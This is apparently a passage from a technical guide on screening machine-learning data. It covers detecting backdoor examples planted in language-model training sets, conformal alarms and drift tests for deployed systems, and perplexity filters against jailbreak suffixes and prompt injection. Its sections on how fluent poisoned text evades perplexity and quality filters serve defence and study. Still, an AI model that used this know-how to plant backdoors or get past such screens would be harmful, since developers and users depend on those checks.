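The number of planted examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 is for a simple behaviour, and other behaviours may need more or fewer examples.

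### Does planted text look unusual?

The planted documents in that experiment ended in random tokens, which should give them very high perplexity, so *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) suggests that perplexity filters may catch such attacks. The planted texts in *Winter Soldier* (2025) were not designed to look natural, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

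Fluent planted text is harder to find, and the older results were already modest. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), a reviewer reading film-review phrases in order of perplexity, highest first, would have found 18 of 50 planted examples after reading 9% of the data. That is four times as many as random reading would find, but many genuine reviews were so elaborately written that they ranked above the planted ones.

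*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted 100 examples with wrong labels and ranked the training set by loss, the negative log-likelihood of the output given the input (the label score described above). Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss cut the attack's success rate to 35.2% but also lowered accuracy by three points. Loss becomes less useful for finding the planted examples as training continues, because the model eventually learns them too.

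In more recent tests, the bad examples often look less unusual to the model than the harmless ones. The planted answers in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the harmless ones. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), flagging high loss had an AUROC of 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others after two rounds of fine-tuning. Flagging low loss would have worked almost perfectly there, but a developer can't know in advance whether to inspect high-loss or low-loss examples, and stock phrases and other harmless, predictable text also have low loss.

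Detectors designed for text anomalies have not done better on such material. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such detectors, and a language model that judged each example's quality, on a mix of 100 planted examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations caught nothing, because the planted examples read like ordinary training data. Web-scale filters have the same problem. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that standard filtering keeps 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural ones, a difference they do not consider significant.

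### 250 planted records among ten million

Suppose a screen catches 90% of planted records and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones. In a set of ten million records with 250 planted, it catches 225. It also flags about 100,000 clean records, so roughly 0.2% of its flags are right. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need about 42 working weeks. For half of the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about one clean record in 44,000.

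Even the 90% is optimistic, because it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.995 if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. The pretrained detector ICED averaged 0.767 on contaminated tables. Under the same assumption and at the same false-alarm rate, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 24 of the 250.

In a smaller set of 5,000 records, 250 of them planted, the same hypothetical screen would catch 225 planted records and wrongly flag about 48 others, so 83% of the flags would be right. Reviewing flags by hand is therefore realistic for a small fine-tuning set, if the reviewer can recognise a planted record by reading it.

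### When planted records form a cluster

The false-alarm problem would remain even if every planted record were an outlier. A surprisingly small set of similar records can also stop being outliers, like the copies of the garbled message.

Suppose a table has 20 independent Gaussian columns, and the 250 planted records form a cluster half as wide as the main one in every column. As in the earlier contaminated mixture, their component's small weight lowers their log-likelihood, here by 10.6, but its narrowness raises it by 13.9. On average the planted records score 3.3 higher than clean ones. With ten columns, the narrowness would add only 6.9 and they would score lower than clean ones, so a wider table can make a tight group harder to detect.

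Fitting the model to a small random sample of the data would help. A 1% sample would contain two or three of the planted records, too few for the model to form a cluster around them. The density it assigned to the other planted records would then depend on the clean data, so the screen would catch them only if clean records are sparse nearby.

Searching instead for suspiciously dense groups can also fail. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) flagged code samples that were unusually predictable for a model trained on the poisoned data. The score seemed to detect near-duplicates among the planted samples. With the near-duplicates removed, it caught only 1% of the planted samples at one standard setting, and catching 80% would have meant discarding about 72% of the data.

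### Looking inside the trained model

A planted pattern, or trigger, may be hard to notice in the raw data but important to the model trained on it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) relies on this difference. Training encourages a classifier to amplify the trigger in its internal representations, because the trigger alone predicts the label. Planted images that overlapped with clean ones in the raw data formed a separate group in these representations.

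*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes how to apply the method to models of code. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and takes its internal vector R(x) for each example. For each label, the developer subtracts the average vector R̄, finds the direction v in which the remainders vary most, and scores each example by

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

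The records with the highest scores are suspect. Unlike a density screen, which looks for isolated records, the method looks for a direction that a whole group shares.

The planted group must be large enough to affect the variance. If the clean vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction and the planted ones lie six units away, a planted share of 5% adds 1.7 to the variance in that direction, enough for the direction to stand out clearly. With 250 planted examples in ten million, the increase is 0.0009, far too little to notice. Screening each label separately raises the planted share, but ordinary pretraining text has no labels.

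The separation may also not appear. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the method to sets of 800 images, each including 100 planted ones. The method flagged 135 images per set, but it found no planted images in most sets and about half of the planted images in one set.

Later detectors for language models use the gradient, the change to the model's weights that one example would cause. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly each example's gradient spreads over different directions, and finds that the gradients of planted examples spread more evenly. This is perhaps because planted examples train the model on both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. Scoring an example takes 20 to 50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, so ten million examples would take two to six days.

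The table shows their results for one attack on a question-and-answer dataset in which 10% of the examples were planted. The last two columns are calculated from the published recall and F1.

| Detector | What it examines | Planted examples caught | Flags that were right | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Clusters of internal vectors | 100% | 35% | 20% |
| GraCeFul | Clusters of gradients | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost none |
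| GradSentry | Spread of each gradient | 100% | 56% | 9% |

All three reduced the attack's success to zero in this test. With ONION, which removes words that raise a text's perplexity, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in 10 of 16 settings.

These results are far better than perplexity's, but the tests were easier because planted examples made up a much larger share of the data. Zhao and colleagues tested shares of 1% and above, and 250 in ten million is 400 times rarer than 1%. If GradSentry still flagged 9% of clean examples in a dataset of ten million, it would raise about 900,000 false alarms.

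*TraceGuard* (2026) also searches collections of captioned images for patterns that planted records share. It sets how much data to remove without needing the number of records an attacker planted. Its tests covered 19 attack configurations, and it kept much more clean data than some competing defences, but it still removes some harmless records when nobody has planted anything.

### Rare examples are worth keeping

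The developer could delete everything flagged without reviewing it if 1% of ten million records seems a small loss, but the deleted records would not be a random 1%.

Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model may have to memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy. Here, a model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not have without it. Many datasets have a long tail of small subgroups, some with only one training example. The learner cannot tell whether that example is an error or the only example of a real subgroup, so ignoring it risks mistakes on every later case from that subgroup.

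Suppose 10% of all cases belong to 10,000 rare subgroups of equal size, and the training set has 100,000 records. Each subgroup has one record on average, and about 3,700 of them have exactly one. Those 3,700 subgroups account for 3.7% of future cases. If the model could get these cases right only after training on that one example, deleting the 3,700 records would lower accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points, with all of the loss on rare cases.

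*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also combine memorised rare examples to handle combinations it has never seen. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

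Memorisation also doesn't show which rare records to keep. *SoK* (2023), another survey, explains that a useless or mislabelled example can affect the model's prediction on that same example as strongly as a valuable rare one does. Only the valuable example improves predictions on other cases, and a density score contains no information about that. The losses on symbolic problems in the perplexity experiments look like an example of this problem, since code and mathematics make up a small part of a mostly English collection.

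### Whose text the filters remove

A density screen measures rarity, so it tends to flag text from communities that contribute little to a collection. Seo and colleagues added Turkish text to English text and counted how often it fell among the 10% of documents with the most unusual average token frequency. When the Turkish part was 1% of the size of the English part, 50% of it fell in that group, compared with 13% when the two parts were equally large. When Chinese text was added at 1%, almost all of it fell in that group. The quality of the writing was the same in every case.

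Seo and colleagues consider this partly desirable, because a model can't learn a language from a handful of documents. That argument doesn't apply to dialects, which a model could learn partly from text in the rest of the language.

Most of the evidence on dialects and social groups concerns word lists and quality classifiers, not density models. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested a quality filter on American high school newspapers. According to the summary in *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, such filters can favour text that resembles the writing of wealthier or more educated groups, and the text they rated highly did not match other standards of quality, such as truthfulness. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often under-represented in open pretraining collections, and notes that the block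 list for C4, a well-known collection, disproportionately removes text in this dialect.

A perplexity filter may well have the same bias, since its reference model is trained on collections in which these groups are already scarce. A developer can check by comparing removal rates between groups before deleting anything. *AboutMe* (2024) offers one way to do this, by relating ten filters' decisions to how people describe themselves on their web pages. Some collections already use a separate threshold for each language. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, the web collection FineWeb2 derives each threshold from documents in that language.

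### What to do with a flagged record

Planted documents are so rare that a screen run on a large collection raises too many false flags for people to read, but deleting every flagged record may still work. In the example with ten million records, deletion would leave 25 planted documents, and Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' results, GraCeFul missed 11% of the planted examples and the trigger still did not work. But the example assumes that the screen catches 90% of the planted documents. If it caught 26%, as a detector with an AUROC of 0.883 would under the same assumptions, 185 would remain, and nobody has shown that 185 is safe.

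The developer could instead down-weight the flagged records by keeping one in ten at random. About 48 planted documents would remain, along with a tenth of the rare valid ones. This suits a language or subject with many flagged documents, because some of them would remain. A subgroup with only one record would have a 90% chance of losing it. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* describes a coarser alternative, which is to change how much text is sampled from each domain without judging individual documents.

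Flags that mean little individually can be informative when grouped by source. Suppose the ten million records come from 10,000 sources with 1,000 records each. A clean source would have about 10 flags, give or take 3. If all 250 planted records came from one source, that source would have about 230 flags, and the developer could investigate it first. If they came from 250 different sources, each would have about 11 flags, which is within the normal variation for a clean source. Graf and colleagues' planted comments fit the second case because they would be scattered across other people's websites.

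A developer who has seen a model misbehave can try to trace the behavior to the training examples that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares the internal representations and gradients of a bad output with those of the training examples. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them planted, this method ranked the planted examples above the rest almost perfectly. The developer doesn't have to define "unusual" because the search starts from a known bad output. But the method works only after someone has found that output, and a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

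For a fine-tuning set of a few thousand records, a person can read the flagged records, correct wrong labels and keep the rare cases. For pretraining text, using a density score to choose which sources and samples to inspect is safer than using it to delete documents, unless the flagged documents are clearly junk, such as pages of line breaks.

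## Can the screen catch unfamiliar inputs after deployment?

Most inputs to a deployed system are unlabeled, and often nobody looks at them. To screen them, the operator has to use each input's log-likelihood to decide whether to flag it before the system's answer takes effect. A threshold taken from the fitted distribution, like the 95% rule for heights, gives the intended false-alarm rate only if the model fits well. A conformal p-value can be used to set the false-alarm rate without requiring a good fit.

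### Turning a score into an alarm

The operator fits the density model to one part of the reference data and uses it to score n other reference records, the calibration records. A new input then gets

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as unusual) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 999 calibration records and the new input has a log-likelihood of −14.2. If four calibration records score −14.2 or lower, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none does, it is 0.001, the lowest possible value. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.01 flags an input when at most nine calibration records score as low or lower.

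If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration records, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing among the lowest ten. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this holds for any score, including one from a complicated model that nobody fully understands.

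The argument requires the 1,000 records to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that the score must also be learned without the calibration records. Records used in the fit tend to score too high, so an operator who calibrated on them would get more than 1% false alarms. Exchangeability also fails if the calibration records come from one hospital and the new inputs from another, or if the inputs have changed since the operator collected the calibration records.

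The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the screen can still miss unfamiliar inputs. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns unusually high likelihoods to images of house numbers, so their p-values would be close to 1 and nearly all of them would pass.

### Ten thousand alarms a day

A screen with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million ordinary requests daily. Reviewing each for one minute would take 21 people working eight hours. If the service also received 1,000 unfamiliar requests that day and the screen caught all of them, only about 9% of the alarms would be for unfamiliar requests.

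The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The true rate varies from set to set, and Bates and colleagues show that with 999 records it follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. For 90% of calibration sets, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%, or between 5,400 and 15,700 false alarms a day. Bates and colleagues also provide corrected p-values for operators who want more certainty. These are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 records and a share of 90%, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the screen flags fewer inputs.

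When a reviewer must check each alarm, the operator may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank whose staff must review suspicious transactions and perhaps call the customer. They prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps this share at or below a chosen level α on average. The procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

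The procedure needs many calibration records when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose it screens a million inputs with α set to 10%. With 999 calibration records, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure can flag inputs with that p-value only if there are at least 10,000 of them. About 1,000 ordinary inputs would get it by chance, so even if 1,000 foreign inputs did too, the total would be only about 2,000 and the procedure would flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration records, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001, and only 1,000 inputs need to have it. If the 1,000 foreign inputs and about 100 ordinary ones did, the procedure would flag all 1,100.

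### Testing a batch for drift

Some changes are too small to make any single input unusual. Suppose a clinic buys a new height gauge that reads 2 cm too high. The 95% rule now flags 5.5% of adults instead of 5%, and nobody would notice the difference. But the average of 1,000 heights has a standard error of only 0.32 cm, so a 2 cm shift in that average is more than six standard errors and easy to detect.

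Checking a batch as a whole can also reveal faults that individual density scores miss. Each reading from the instrument that sticks near 170 cm looks normal, but a thousand heights with a standard deviation of 1 cm instead of 10 are obviously wrong.

To check for drift, meaning a change in the inputs over time, the operator tests whether a recent sample and a reference sample could come from the same distribution. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function that is close to 1 for two similar records and close to 0 for two very different ones:

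MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the recent sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

The value is large when records resemble their own sample more than the other one. To test whether chance could explain a large value, the operator pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and counts the splits that give a value at least as large. With 999 random splits, the p-value is (1 + that count)/1,000, the same form as the conformal p-value.

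In high-dimensional data, the test works better if each input is first reduced to fewer numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried many kinds of shift in *Failing Loudly* and got the best results from two-sample tests when they used a pretrained classifier for this reduction.

Combining the conformal p-values of the individual inputs in a batch may be simpler, but it can cause far more false alarms than intended. All the p-values depend on the same calibration records, so an unlucky calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues analysed Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. For large samples, if the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

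*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested drift detection on the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The model used 91 columns, mostly laboratory results and administrative data, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers simulated its use over time and applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to its outputs in a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

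At one hospital, the shift test detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. The model's predictions also got worse for several groups of patients, with the AUROC falling by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. The shift test detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. A shift test can miss a shift if it averages over too long a period. The pandemic period as a whole did not differ detectably from earlier data, but the moving window raised an alarm in April 2020, during the first wave.

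Averaging over patients can also hide drift. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, warns that stable totals can conceal it in vulnerable groups. Suppose a measurement shifts by one standard deviation in a group that makes up 2% of patients. In a sample of 1,000 patients, the overall average moves by 0.02 standard deviations, less than its standard error of 0.03. The average for the 20 patients in the group moves by one standard deviation, more than four times its standard error of 0.22.

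A batch alarm doesn't identify which inputs are unfamiliar, and it comes only after the system has answered many of them. To stop individual answers, operators still need a score for each input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for detecting both unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

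An operator usually wants to stop wrong answers, and screens for unfamiliar inputs as a proxy. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would catch a classifier's errors. They could simulate this detector because they knew which test images were out-of-distribution.

One classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 80.4% of those brightened by a factor of two and 55.2% of those brightened by a factor of three. In an equal mix of ordinary and triple-brightness photographs, a perfect detector of brightening would catch 88% of the classifier's errors, but 55% of the answers it rejected would be correct. If the brightening were by a factor of two, 80% of the rejected answers would be correct.

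If the foreign images show objects from classes the classifier wasn't trained on, all of its answers on them are wrong, so a perfect detector of foreign images never rejects a correct answer. But it still misses the classifier's errors on familiar images. In 18 tests of this kind, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%.

Li and colleagues make a more general objection. They argue that most detectors built on classifiers measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Some measure whether the input's embedding is far from those seen in training, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

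Their experiments show where the answers differ:

- They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.
- Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.
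- They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that kept 95% of familiar examples, uncertainty scores accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

Detection improved only slowly as models grew. Li and colleagues estimated the best result any detector could achieve from a network's embeddings by training a classifier on the embeddings of ordinary and foreign images. On a difficult set of foreign images, even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data had an estimated best AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection in most tests, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points.

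Density models avoid confusing unfamiliar inputs with inputs whose labels are uncertain. Li and colleagues still object to them, because turning a density into the probability that an input is foreign requires assuming a distribution for foreign inputs, as Bishop's formula does. They also question whether rejecting unfamiliar inputs is the right goal. A hospital may be better served by a model that works well on images from a new scanner than by one that rejects them.

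Later work has mostly supported the criticism of classifiers. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under idealised training, a classifier trained on only one kind of image discards the features that identify that kind. For example, a network can learn to tell diseases apart on X-rays without representing what makes an image an X-ray, so it may fail to flag an image that isn't one. On the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* benchmark (2026), every detector built on a supervised classifier accepted most of the foreign images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

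*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) adds that some poor results come from faulty tests. One benchmark labeled a class as out-of-distribution even though the model had trained on it, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, because benchmark flaws can be fixed.

### Using two signals

If unfamiliarity and uncertainty are different, an operator can measure both. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* tests this on a classifier that judges whether recordings of brain activity are normal. The test set contained ordinary recordings and a copy of each with the wrong sampling rate, a mistake that happens in practice. The system could be set to decline to answer when a recording looked unfamiliar, when the classifier's confidence was low, or when either was true.

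| Rule | Share of recordings answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 67.5% |
| Decline if confidence is low | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Decline if unfamiliar | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Decline in either case | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The unfamiliarity rule rejected almost all of the altered recordings and restored accuracy to 80.5%, the classifier's level on ordinary recordings. Rejecting low-confidence recordings gave little protection against altered ones, but it identified ordinary recordings that were hard to judge. On ordinary recordings alone, the low-confidence rule raised accuracy to 83.8%, while the unfamiliarity rule barely changed accuracy.

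The unfamiliarity score came from a generative model that maps each recording to noise, and it measured whether that noise looked like the Gaussian noise used in training. Plain likelihood from the same model had an AUROC of 0.143 on the altered recordings, so a screen based on it would have passed most of them. This is another case of likelihood inversion, since resampling makes a recording smoother.

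*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods optimised for detecting foreign inputs generally do worse at predicting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for judging a system on both tasks together, because real inputs include hard cases and foreign ones.

Batch alarms have the same ambiguity. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 numbers and computes its outputs from them with a final linear layer. The researchers shifted those numbers only in directions the final layer ignores, which left every output unchanged. A drift test on a compressed version of the numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

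They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. The internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. To see which signal predicted harm, they measured how much each alteration increased the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The shift in the average output probability predicted this increase best. The internal signals predicted it no better than a guess based on the average increase from other alterations.

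However, the ranking changed with the definition of harm. An internal signal best predicted losses in AUROC, while the average output probability did worse than the simple guess. The two classifiers were fairly weak on these X-rays, with average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two stronger networks showed the same separation between internal and output alarms. An operator can treat an internal alarm as a reason to check the scanner or the data processing, but not as evidence that the answers have become worse.

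### Perplexity filters on chatbot inputs

Chatbot operators can screen prompts by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text lower probability. The filter targets prompts to which an automated search has added a string of tokens to make the chatbot comply with a harmful request. These strings are usually gibberish, so they have very high perplexity.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two versions of a perplexity filter. One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other computes it in windows of ten tokens so that a long ordinary passage can't hide a short strange one. Both detected all the prompts produced by a standard automated attack. But across several models, the filter also wrongly flagged about one in ten ordinary requests.

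The same test shows that the filter does not detect harmful content. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. Hostile inputs in fluent language can have perplexity as low as that of ordinary text.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on protecting Google's model from instructions hidden in material such as emails, similarly says the filter is likely to work only on attacks that people can't read. It also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit all topics. An operator could calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of content, but would need calibration prompts for each and a reliable way to tell the kinds apart.

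### Evidence from systems in use

Most of these results come from simulations or artificial alterations. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, itself a feasibility study on simulated data, finds only a few recent reports on monitoring clinical AI in routine operation. Badea and colleagues cite one study of chest X-rays from real practice, in which monitors of the input data detected changes while the model's overall performance stayed the same. No one appears to have published a trial of an automatic tabular density model on live medical, fraud or chatbot traffic.

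Measuring whether alarms coincide with errors is difficult because the correct answers arrive late or never. According to *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*, a study of medical diagnostics, tracking accuracy is the ideal way to monitor a model but is impractical, because staff might have to follow patients for years and order tests beyond normal care.

### Choosing a response

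An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better outcome than letting the system answer. The operator has four main options.

**Abstaining** means the system gives no answer. This is quick and needs no staff, but the harm it does depends on what happens to the person waiting. In the brain-recording test, the strictest rule left more than half of the recordings unanswered, although half of all the recordings were altered copies.

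The system can pass a flagged input to a person, who can correct the answer and record whether the alarm was justified. Suppose a bank's fraud model misjudges 2% of ordinary transactions and 10% of flagged ones. A mistake costs the bank $50 on average, and a review that would correct it costs $3. Reviewing a flagged transaction then saves $5 on average, while reviewing an ordinary one saves only $1. If the model misjudged only 2% of flagged transactions too, reviewing them would cost more than it saved, however unfamiliar they looked.

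**The system can switch to a simpler fallback**, such as a fixed rule or a model with fewer columns. For instance, if the density model shows that one laboratory value conflicts with the rest of a patient's record, a second model could make the prediction without that value. The operator has to test the fallback on flagged inputs, because a simple model trained on the same data may fail on the same cases.

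When the screen flags an input, the system can answer as usual and store the input for retraining. This option takes the least work and lets the operator look for groups of similar alarms, but it doesn't help the current user. It suits systems whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

An operator can combine these options with two thresholds. With 999 calibration records, the system could send inputs that score below all of them (p = 0.001) to a person and log the others with p-values up to 0.01. Out of a million ordinary requests, it would send about 1,000 for review and log about 9,000.

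### Refitting a stale reference

The reference model describes inputs as they were when it was fitted, but ordinary inputs change over time. Suppose an input column follows a Gaussian and the screen flags the 1% of values farthest from the mean. If the mean then drifts by half a standard deviation, the screen flags 2% of ordinary inputs. If it drifts by one standard deviation, the screen flags 5.8%.

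The operator eventually has to refit the model, and the obvious source of new data is live traffic, which includes the unfamiliar inputs that the screen is supposed to catch. A model refitted to all recent traffic can learn these inputs as a normal cluster, as happened with the near-copies in training data. Someone could cause this deliberately by sending many similar inputs.

Leaving out the flagged inputs creates a different problem, because each refit makes the screen flag more rare but valid inputs. Suppose the screen flags the most extreme 5% of a Gaussian column, and the operator refits the model to the rest. The remaining values have a standard deviation 0.87 times the original, so the new threshold is tighter and flags 8.8% of ordinary inputs. A second round raises this to 11.3%.

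Updating only the calibration records is risky too, because it can hide gradual drift. If the operator always calibrates on last week's traffic, the screen will flag about 1% of inputs however much they have changed since the original fit. Keeping a fixed sample of the original reference data and regularly comparing new batches with it would reveal the drift.

The AI system that the screen protects may also need retraining. In the Toronto simulation, retraining after a drift alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues also report that it raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. A gain that large is hard to believe, because the unchanged model's AUROC would have been at most 0.56, while the study reports 0.75 to 0.87 for several groups of patients.

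Retraining for too long on recent data also made the model lose what it had learned earlier, and adding more data from community hospitals made it steadily worse at academic ones. Subasri and colleagues also warn of feedback loops. For example, if doctors save patients whom the model marked as likely to die, the new data will make it look as if such patients were never at high risk.

Some systems update themselves continuously on the inputs they receive. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Li and Shelhamer examined image classifiers that try to exclude foreign images from these updates, and found that the classifiers still updated on some of them.

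A slower process is safer than automatic retraining. *Artificial Intelligence in Photodynamic Therapy*, a medical review, advises against retraining automatically after drift without version control, because an update can correct one error and worsen results for another group. It recommends running the new version alongside the old one before release, validating it again on outside data and deciding in advance when to revert. For a screen, the operator could refit the density model on a random sample of recent inputs that people have checked, including flagged ones that turned out to be valid. The operator could then compare the old and new versions' alarm rates for each user group before switching.
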